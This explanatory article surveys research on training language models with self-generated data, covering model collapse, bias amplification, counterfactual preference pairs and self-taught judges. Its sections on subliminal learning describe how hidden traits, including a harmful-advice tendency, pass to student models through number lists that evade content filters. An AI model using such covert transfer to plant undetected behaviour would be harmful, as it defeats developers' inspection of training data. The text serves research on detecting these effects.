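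Checking each reasoning step can work better than checking the final answer. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) compared filters for training on multi-step questions. The best results came from keeping examples in which a judge model approved every step, even if the final answer was wrong. Requiring a correct final answer as well made the results worse, perhaps because it removed difficult questions on which the reasoning was mostly sound.

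## What happens when models are trained repeatedly on generated data?

A developer can train a model on generated data, have the new model write the next batch, and repeat. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare content gradually disappears, which researchers call model collapse. Instruction tuning usually avoids severe collapse because developers keep some human data and start each round from the same model. Repeated rounds can still weaken a model's skills or strengthen its social bias, and a model's traits can pass to another model through data that seems unrelated to those traits.

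### How rare tasks disappear

Suppose one instruction in 1,000 asks for a limerick. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 1,000 new instructions. The probability that none of them asks for a limerick is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If that happens and the next model learns only from these 1,000 instructions, it will never generate a request for a limerick, and neither will any later model unless someone adds outside data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies this kind of process, in which each generation depends only on the sample before it.

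Limericks may also survive the first round and disappear later. If $q_t$ is the probability that they have gone by round $t$, then $q_{t+1} \approx e^{q_t - 1}$, starting from $q_0 = 0$. This probability is 37% after one round, 53% after two, 73% after five and 84% after ten. The average frequency across many repetitions of the experiment stays at 1 in 1,000, so limericks make up an average of about 6 in 1,000 instructions in the repetitions where they survive ten rounds. Some kinds of task therefore disappear from the data while others become too common. Larger samples slow this down. With 10,000 instructions per round, the chance of losing limericks in the first round is about 1 in 22,000, but rarer tasks are still likely to be lost.

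In the best-known demonstration of model collapse, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that repeated training on generated text erased low-probability content and made models worse at predicting human writing. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), they identified two causes: limited samples, as in the limerick example, and models that can't represent the original data exactly. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which Llama 3 8B got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text with every round of training on text generated with high randomness.

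Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that this depends on throwing the original data away. Luo and colleagues describe the result as showing that error can stay within a fixed limit if developers keep the real data and add each generated batch to it. In the limerick example, the training data would always include the original 1,000 instructions, with their one limerick. Later batches would also matter less, since the fifth would be only a sixth of the data.

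Some loss can occur even when error is limited. If five generated batches contained no limericks, their frequency would have dropped to 1 in 6,000. Luo and colleagues also cite later work arguing that collapse can persist unless the generated share of the data shrinks toward zero. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) note in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* that researchers have defined "model collapse" in several ways.

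In practice, instruction tuning is closer to the case that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied. Self-Instruct generated one dataset, using prompts that consisted mostly of human-written tasks. Developers also usually start from a model whose pretraining data included limericks, so it can write them even if the tuning data has none. Methods such as self-rewarding training and I-SHEEP are closer to the risky case because they repeat the cycle of generating data and training on it.

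### Five rounds with the human data kept

Luo and colleagues tested whether self-generated tasks help when the human data is kept. They used five instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks of math, science and reasoning. In each of five rounds, the current model generated tasks, an external model (GPT-5 mini) checked and standardized the answers, and the researchers added 500 tasks to the training set. They then trained the original model again on all the data collected so far.

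Human data alone raised the average score by 1.1 points. Adding 2,500 Self-Instruct examples reduced that gain to 0.4 points. Wrong answers are probably not the main reason, since GPT-5 mini had checked them. The choice of tasks is a more likely explanation.

The researchers think this happens because models tend to write tasks they can already do. They estimated Llama 3 8B's skills from its answers to school math questions. They assumed it had a 90% chance of answering correctly if it had every skill a question required, and a 10% chance otherwise. Training on generated data strengthened some skills the model was already good at, such as handling money, and weakened some it was poor at, such as algebra. These estimates are rough, because a language model decided which skills each question required and the researchers fixed the two probabilities in advance.

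Their remedy, KITE, generates tasks that the model fails. It identifies weak skills from wrong answers on the training data and asks the model for new questions that test those skills. To make the questions less predictable, it multiplies each token's probability by its rank raised to the power 0.75, then rescales. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would become about 0.45, 0.38 and 0.17.

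KITE then samples ten answers to each of 2,000 candidate questions and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It drops the 20% of questions whose answers differ least, since these are probably either too easy or ones the model confidently gets wrong. It also drops the 20% whose answers differ most, since these are probably too hard, and chooses 500 of the rest. KITE therefore tends to discard questions to which the model always gives the same wrong answer, even though an external checker could correct those errors.

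KITE raised the average score by 1.9 points, compared with 1.1 for human data alone. In a test on Llama 3 8B, removing the focus on weak skills lowered the average from 45.2 to 43.2, which was no better than before training. Removing the change to token probabilities lowered it by only 0.3 points. In a longer run, Llama 3.2 3B kept improving for nine rounds, with smaller gains each round.

These gains are small, and Luo and colleagues don't claim a significant improvement on the hardest science benchmark. Using GPT-5 mini as the checker also makes the data partly distilled. The researchers point out that Self-Instruct used the same checker and still did worse than human data alone, so checked answers alone can't explain KITE's advantage. But KITE might not work without them, since a model weak at algebra would otherwise write its own algebra answers.

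### Whether habits grow stronger

Repeated training on generated data could also strengthen a model's habits each round. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or a tendency to give harmful advice, then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. When each round of supervised training restarted from the original model, the traits usually stayed about the same or faded. In one setting, a trait lasted 20 rounds without growing stronger.

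Traits rarely grew, and whether they did depended on small details. With 24 initial examples of superstitious optimism and 30 or 40 generated examples per round, the trait became stronger, until the responses were mostly strings of lucky emojis. With 26 initial examples, it almost disappeared. When the researchers trained models on free-form documents instead of chat responses, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

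With DPO, by contrast, traits reliably grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme. In each round, the researchers marked the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected, then continued training the latest model. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented the growth. The setup favors growth because every preference pair rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original. Self-rewarding training compares responses from the same model, so it amplifies a trait this way only if the judge favors that trait.

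### Using several source models

Training a model only on its own output exposes it to one style of writing. Schaffelder and Gatt tested whether a mixture of sources helps in a single round of training. They tuned Llama 3.1 on about 15,000 general instructions with responses written by Llama, by four models of similar size, or by people. The models' responses were about three times as long as the human ones and less varied in wording.

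The researchers measured how predictable the tuned models had become by computing the original Llama's perplexity on their outputs. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on its own responses | Tuned on four models' responses | Tuned on human responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.38 | 2.68 |
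| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 2.41 |

Training each model on its own responses made it slightly more predictable, and using data from four models reversed this. The effect was small compared with that of human data, though perplexity also rises when text is unfamiliar to Llama. A second test gives clearer support for mixing sources. After training on the four models' data, both sizes of Llama predicted new human responses better than they had before tuning. Training on their own data did not improve their predictions.

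The mixture is less useful for studying self-improvement because most of its data is distilled. It also can't show what happens over several rounds.

### Social bias over repeated rounds

Wang and colleagues worried that Self-Instruct could reinforce stereotypes. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a related risk in continued pretraining, where a model learns from plain text without instructions. They first trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. The model then completed each biography from its first 30 tokens, and the researchers trained on the completions for five rounds.

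In the bias test, the model chose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The bias score is the squared difference between how often the model was right about men and about women in each profession, averaged across professions. A higher score means a larger gender gap. The table also shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Round | Gender gap, same model trained further | MMLU | Gender gap, restarted each round | MMLU |
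|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 17.5 | 42.2 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 17.4 | 40.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 14.2 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 17.9 | 39.1 |

The gap widened in line with gender stereotypes, with the model recognizing female nurses more reliably than male nurses, and male professors more reliably than female professors.

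Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias appears before the usual signs of collapse. The first round supports this, since the gap grew while MMLU hardly changed. But by the fifth round, the model trained further each time had lost 10 points on MMLU, which made the collapse easy to see. Perplexity improved throughout, from 16.1 to 10.6, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training data, and generated text is easier to predict.

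The gap also did not grow steadily. With restarts, nearly all the increase came in the first round. In another version, the model wrote new biographies from scratch after seeing three human biographies as examples. When the same model was trained further each time, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, while MMLU accuracy dropped to about chance. The results are a good reason to measure bias separately, but they come from one very small model and don't show how large instruction-tuned models behave.

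### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the biographies, a reader could in principle find the stereotypes. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a case where there seems to be nothing to find, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the experiment as follows:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls.
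2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362.
3. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the right format.
4. They train a student on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often names owls. It may also mention them in answers to everyday requests, such as one for a short story.

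Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not between models that started from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize the theory in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. If both models start from the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction similar to the change that gave the teacher its trait. If they start from different weights, training on the same outputs need not have that effect.

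A student now seems much more likely to pick up its teacher's preference when both are the same model, though this doesn't seem to be strictly required. Tang and colleagues trained small Pythia models on number lists from a teacher that favored an animal, and compared them with controls trained on lists from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the animal more than every control did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

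### Why content filters miss it

A content filter that looks for statements about the trait finds none in a list of numbers, because the signal is statistical. A teacher model with a preference for owls produces some numbers slightly more often than it otherwise would. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. The random lists retained 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in another model family, OLMo. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces much of the effect to the few tokens at which teachers with different biases would produce different outputs. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect.

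Something similar can happen with ordinary instructions. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, a teacher model with a preference, such as liking the United Kingdom, answered Alpaca instructions. Rules and a judge model told what to look for removed any answer that referred to the country. Student models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Later researchers found that the answers contained faint traces that people and judge models could often identify, so better content filters might catch some of this, but they couldn't do the same for numbers.

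How strongly a trait transfers depends on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. When training could change every weight, the student named cats as its favorite animal 3% of the time. With the most restricted form of LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, it did so 87% of the time. They chose the training settings that gave the strongest transfer, so these figures are close to a worst case.

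Feng and colleagues also got strong transfer without LoRA when they used 500,000 lists, so Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) seem to have been wrong to conclude, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect depends on LoRA. But Nief and colleagues were right that the effect can be fragile. They trained a Qwen model under a standing instruction that called it ChatGPT. The trained model named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that instruction and 13.0% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

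### What this means for self-generated data

By definition, self-generated data meets the condition of a shared base model. That alone doesn't give the student a new trait. If a model $p_\theta$ answers instruction $x$ by ordinary sampling and then trains on its answers, the average push on its weights at the start of training is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

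because the probabilities always add up to 1. A particular sample will still push the weights somewhat at random, but there is no built-in tendency for existing traits to grow. This fits the supervised results from Roe and colleagues, in which traits mostly persisted or faded.

The average push is no longer zero if the model writes its responses under a prompt that the developer removes before training. Self-Align does this deliberately with its 16 principles. Training could also pass on unintended tendencies caused by such a prompt, even through responses on other subjects.

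Filtering can have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues tested a method that selects preference pairs from an existing dataset based on how much a prompt about loving owls shifts a model toward the preferred response. A student model trained on those pairs with DPO can acquire a liking for owls, even though no owl-loving model wrote the responses. A model that filters its own data could therefore pass on a bias through the examples it keeps.

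The risk is more direct when an instruction-tuned model writes training data for its own base model, as in *Magpie*. The two share a base but have different traits, as in the original experiment. The developer wants the student to learn some of the teacher's traits, but it could also pick up habits that nobody has looked for. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions passed from teacher to student in seven of eight instruction-tuned models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

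Most of this research concerns simple preferences, so it doesn't show that complex behavior transfers as easily. Generating the data with a model from another family should weaken the effect, but the data would be distilled and could contain facts the student model hasn't learned. Inspecting the data can't rule out the effect, because the same dataset can have almost no effect under one training method and a strong one under another, so developers also have to test the trained model, including on subjects the data never mentions.

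## Can a model make its own counterfactual training pairs?

A model that can't reliably grade its own answers can still produce a worse answer when a developer changes the instruction. For example, the developer can delete "casual" from "Ask my supervisor for leave in 20 casual words" and have the model answer what remains. The developer assumes that this answer fits the original request less well than an answer to the full instruction, so no judge has to compare them. Researchers have trained both chat models and judges this way without human preference labels. The method can strengthen the effect of constraints that already influence a model's answers, but it does little for constraints that don't.

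### How MuSC builds a pair

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MuSC*, had one model do every step and then trained that model on the result:

1. Split a complex instruction into its constraints.
2. Delete about 30% of the constraints at random, but never the first, which usually sets the task.
3. Write one instruction from the full list and another from the shortened list.
4. Answer both instructions.
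5. Use DPO to make the answer to the full instruction more likely than the answer to the shortened one.

They discarded instructions with fewer than three constraints or more than ten, and pairs with identical answers. They did not check whether the rejected answer broke the deleted constraints.

In one pair, the instruction was to rewrite a sentence about flying pigs in C# without changing its meaning. The preferred answer was a C# program that muddled the meaning, and the rejected answer was an ordinary English sentence. The label is still reasonable because the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one.

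The paired answers can be ranked only under the full instruction, because an answer to the full instruction normally satisfies the shortened one too. As with DPO on the polite instruction alone, the loss doesn't stop the model from using a style when the instruction doesn't ask for it.

### Giving some tokens more weight

Ordinary DPO counts every token in an answer equally. MuSC weights each token by comparing how certain the model is under the two instructions. It measures uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the probability of each possible next token $v$. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost sure what comes next. For token $t$, the weight is

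$$w_t = \begin{cases} \min\big(2,\; H_{\text{full}}(t)/H_{\text{short}}(t)\big) & \text{in the preferred answer} \\ \min\big(2,\; H_{\text{short}}(t)/H_{\text{full}}(t)\big) & \text{in the rejected answer} \end{cases}$$

and it multiplies that token's log-ratio in the DPO loss.

Suppose the full instruction asks for a casual message. The model puts most of its probability on a few opening words (entropy 0.5), but without "casual" it spreads the probability over many greetings (entropy 1.5). "Hey" in the preferred answer then gets a weight of 0.33. "Dear" in the rejected answer would get 3, which the cap reduces to 2. Training therefore pushes the model away from "Dear" much harder than toward "Hey".

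Huang and colleagues interpret the weights as a sign of whether a token fits the instruction, which is only partly right because entropy describes the whole range of options at that point, whichever token the answer contains. Comparing instructions does seem to matter. Llama 3 8B fully satisfied 34% of instructions on CFBench with the comparison, and 28% when the weights came from uncertainty under one instruction. The weights also limited side effects. In one setting, Llama's score on the HumanEval coding test fell from 59.2 to 56.7 after training without them and rose to 62.2 with them.

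### Better labels or bigger differences?

The researchers tested MuSC on 2,000 existing instructions and in a harder setting where the model also wrote the instructions, starting from 10 examples. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct in the harder setting. Self-rewarding training and I-SHEEP normally rely on the model's own grades.

| Training | CFBench, instructions fully satisfied | FollowBench, instructions fully satisfied | AlpacaEval 2, win rate |
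|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 62.4% | 21.1% |
| Self-rewarding | 0.26 | 61.2% | 19.2% |
| Self-rewarding, graded in parts | 0.28 | 64.3% | 19.0% |
| Self-rewarding, graded by GPT-4 | 0.25 | 62.2% | 19.6% |
| I-SHEEP | 0.29 | 62.8% | 22.0% |
| MuSC | 0.32 | 66.7% | 23.9% |

MuSC raised Qwen2 7B's CFBench score from 0.36 to 0.42, and I-SHEEP raised it to 0.40. With existing instructions, MuSC also raised the score from 0.20 to 0.28 for a Llama model that had received only supervised instruction tuning.

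In the GPT-4 row, a much stronger judge didn't help on CFBench, which suggests that weak grading was not the main problem with self-rewarding training. Huang and colleagues point out that a model's answers to the same instruction usually differ little, which leaves even a good judge with few useful pairs. Changing the instruction makes the answers differ more. MuSC's advantage may therefore come as much from more distinct answers as from avoiding a weak judge.

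### Why did deleting constraints beat replacing them?

The researchers also tried replacing constraints with their opposites or with unrelated ones. They used existing instructions for this test.

| Change to the constraints | Llama 3 8B, CFBench | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2 7B, CFBench | Qwen2 7B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 21.1% | 0.36 | 15.5% |
| Delete | 0.34 | 23.4% | 0.43 | 19.3% |
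| Replace with the opposite | 0.28 | 18.9% | 0.37 | 17.8% |
| Replace with something unrelated | 0.28 | 20.5% | 0.39 | 19.1% |

Deletion did best throughout, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The paper reports Llama's CFBench score with MuSC and existing instructions as 0.30 in one table and 0.34 in another, although the AlpacaEval results are identical in both tables. If 0.30 is correct, deletion's lead over replacement is only 0.02.

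DeMoRecon and IOPO both improved models by replacing constraints. Replacement did worse than deletion in MuSC, but the results don't conflict, because replacement still raised CFBench scores there and neither of the other methods' experiments compared the two. Huang and colleagues attribute replacement's weaker results to rejected answers that are too unlike the preferred ones. Higher deletion rates also hurt performance, with AlpacaEval scores falling sharply as the rate approached 50%.

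Replacement may also be at a disadvantage because MuSC never trains on the changed instruction. IOPO trains on both the original and the changed instruction, so it gets more out of each replacement.

The quality of the edits could matter too. Deleting a constraint requires no new writing, but in MuSC a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to write each replacement, a task for which DeMoRecon and IOPO used much stronger models. Even a well-written negative constraint can fail, because models may interpret the constraint correctly and still violate it, a problem that *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) investigates. If "mention Friday" becomes "don't mention Friday" and the model still mentions Friday, the answer that was meant to violate the original constraint satisfies it.

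Finally, models probably overlook a constraint more often than they do its opposite, so deleting the constraint would produce more realistic mistakes than reversing it. An answer that does the opposite may be so unlikely under the original instruction that the model already ranks the pair correctly, in which case DPO gives the pair little weight.

An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing deletion with replacement in one direction and in both, using edits from the small model and from a stronger one. Every condition would use the same instructions and number of pairs, and programs would check every label. If replacement caught up only when training ran in both directions, direction would be the likely cause. If it caught up only when the stronger model made the edits, their quality would be the likely cause. If it never caught up, realistic mistakes would become the best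 explanation. The test should include minimal pairs and repeated training runs, since the differences are small.

*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* reports that removing any of its relations lowered scores, which is a reason to use several kinds of edit. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote its own answers, the method raised the model's average over four test sets from 52.8 to 57.5, while two other methods that used the model's own answers left it below 50. DeepSeek still wrote the edited instructions and the checking programs, so Qwen only partly made its own pairs.

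### Training a judge on answers to the wrong question

The same idea can produce training data for judges. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) started with 20,582 human requests that involved reasoning. For each one, a Mixtral model wrote an ordinary answer. It then wrote a modified instruction that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and a good answer to the modified instruction.

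The judge, Llama 3 70B, learned to prefer the ordinary answer through repeated rounds of training:

1. A model compares the two answers up to 15 times, explaining its reasoning each time.
2. The researchers keep one explanation that reaches the intended verdict, or discard the pair if none does.
3. They train the original Llama on the explanations they kept.
4. The newly trained judge writes the explanations for the next round.

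On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two responses, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after the first round and reached 88.3% after the fifth. Training on human preference labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset gave 85.6% after one round and 87.0% at best.

Mixtral wrote the answer pairs and the first round of explanations, so the data was partly distilled from Mixtral. When Llama wrote everything instead, the first round still raised accuracy to 81.4%. Changing the instruction scored 83.8%, compared with 80.7% for asking Mixtral directly for a bad answer, probably because a good answer to a slightly different question is harder to reject quickly.

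The largest gain was in RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Much of that category comes from LLMBar, where many wrong responses answer a related instruction instead of the one given, so the test closely resembles the training data.

Results on other tests were less consistent. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a Self-Taught Evaluator with Llama 3.1 70B without evaluator training. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the better answer in both orders.

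| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Self-Taught Evaluator | EvalPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (subtle errors and misleading style) | 64.9% | 73.6% | 80.0% |
| FollowBenchEval (constraints) | 44.4% | 46.8% | 56.6% |
| JudgeBench (difficult questions) | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |

The gain on FollowBenchEval is about five of its 205 pairs. JudgeBench shows no gain, perhaps because spotting an answer to the wrong question is different from finding an error in an answer to the right one.

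Saha and colleagues' EvalPlanner reused the earlier answer pairs, added math solutions with right and wrong final answers, and trained Llama to plan an evaluation before carrying it out. This helped considerably with constraints, so the original training had not captured everything useful in the pairs, though the math data may explain some of the improvement. JudgeBench scores barely changed.

Later methods extend the approach. *J1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train judges on synthetic pairs, rewarding correct and consistent verdicts. *MUSIC* (2025) creates pairs of whole conversations and, in one of each pair, prompts a simulated assistant to give a worse reply at every turn. In *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), a model attempts a problem, writes an instruction designed to cause flawed reasoning, and learns to avoid the reasoning it produces.

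### Changing what a model does by default

In MuSC, the training instruction contains the constraint the model should follow. Butcher (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO*, usually left the constraint out so that the model would adopt a style without being asked. The table applies these methods to the leave request and shortens each instruction to its last few words.

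| Method | Training instruction | Preferred answer responds to | Rejected answer responds to | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSC | "20 casual words" | "20 casual words" | "20 words" | Follow the word "casual" |
| Encourage a style | "20 words" | "20 casual words" | "20 words" | Be casual by default |
| Discourage a style | "20 words" | "20 words" | "20 casual words" | Avoid being casual by default |
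| Contrast two styles | "20 words" | "20 polite words" | "20 casual words" | Be polite rather than casual by default |
| Ignore an instruction | "20 casual words" | "20 words" | "20 casual words" | Ignore the word "casual" |

MuSC and the method for ignoring an instruction use the same two answers and the same training instruction but with opposite labels. The label reflects what the developer wants, not a property of the answers.

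Butcher tested these methods on Mistral 7B with 1,000 examples per experiment. News summaries originally mentioned an average of 4.37 named people and places. Telling the model to censor names reduced this to 1.25, and training it to censor them without being told reduced it to 0.20. When a prompt then asked for full names, the average rose to 1.78. Training the model to ignore that request lowered it to 0.32.

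Encouraging an abstract style was less successful. Training Mistral on answers written under an instruction to be unbiased lowered its score on BBQ, a test of social bias where higher is better, from 61.7% to 59.4%, and on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 81.8% to 61.4%. Training it to avoid deliberately biased answers instead raised the scores to 66.9% and 84.2%.

Butcher suggests that the model had trouble following such an abstract instruction. But adding the same instruction to the untrained model's prompt raised its BBQ score to 67.0%, so the model could follow it on that test. The instruction may instead have made little relevant difference to answers to the general questions used for training. DPO would then have learned from whatever else differed between the answers.

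### When the label is wrong

One training example in *Self-Taught Evaluators* has an instruction to find the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". The preferred answer gives a percentage difference of 35%. The rejected answer, written for a changed version of the instruction, uses the same formula and gives a percentage increase of 35%. The answers are equally good, but the judge's explanation for choosing the preferred one is that it uses a "more specific" term, so training on this example teaches the judge to invent a reason.

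Sampling 15 explanations does little to remove such cases. If the judge reaches the intended verdict with probability $p$ each time, the pair survives with probability $1-(1-p)^{15}$. A tie that the judge decides at random almost always survives. A pair with a wrong label survives 96% of the time even if the judge agrees with the label only 20% of the time.

Other ways of assigning labels without a judge can be worse. *J-Zero* (2026) labels pairs according to how it produced the answers, then checks the labels with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude's choices matched more than 60% of the labels in every round for one type of pair. In another type, *J-Zero* labeled the answer that broke the problem into parts as the better one, and Claude's choices matched only 21.1% of those labels in the first round.

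For constraints, the reliability of the label depends on how much the instruction changes the model's behavior. Let $s$ be the probability that the model satisfies a constraint when asked, and $q$ the probability that it does so anyway. If the two answers are independent, the preferred answer alone satisfies the constraint with probability $s(1-q)$, and the rejected answer alone does so with probability $(1-s)q$. The difference is

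$$s(1-q) - (1-s)q = s - q$$

Suppose the model writes politely 90% of the time when asked and 80% of the time otherwise. Then 18% of pairs show the intended contrast, 8% show the reverse, and the rest show none. If it writes casually 80% of the time when asked and 10% otherwise, 72% show the intended contrast and 2% the reverse. If the model ignores a constraint, it satisfies it equally often whether asked or not ($s = q$), so the pairs provide no consistent signal about that constraint. Making more pairs the same way wouldn't help, but a stronger model or a verifier could supply better ones.

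Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, tested labels of this kind with people. They added constraints to an instruction one at a time and had the model answer each version. They labelled the answer written just before a constraint was added as breaking that constraint, and the next answer as meeting it. They trained a reward model on these examples for constraints such as style, and used programs for constraints that code can check.

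Three students ranked 50 sets of five answers, and their rankings closely matched the intended order (Kendall's tau of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the assumption that answers improve as the model sees more of the constraints. It doesn't directly measure how often an answer met a missing constraint by chance, which would make its label wrong. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be noisy, but report that human labels did not make the reward model significantly more accurate.

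Reinforcement learning with these rewards raised Qwen2.5 7B's CFBench score from 47 to 52, compared with 48 for self-rewarding training. The checking programs explain part of the gain. Another 7-billion-parameter model scored 40 on CFBench when trained without them, compared with 42 with the full method and 36 before training. The method still relied on GPT-4o to write the constraints.

A more direct remedy is to check each pair. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) train small judges to decide whether a single answer meets a criterion, such as containing no invented facts. For each labeled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a contrasting answer to the same query. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two in both orders, and the researchers keep the pair only if both verdicts match the intended label. This check would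 probably catch many ties like the one about percentages, because the comparing model's choice would often change with the order.

Adding these pairs to the labeled answers raised Qwen3-8B's average F1 score from 87.9 to 90.4. Before training, the model scored 74.5, and training on the pairs alone raised that only to 75.9. These comparisons don't show how much the check helps. Other models also write and check the pairs, so the judge no longer makes its own training data.
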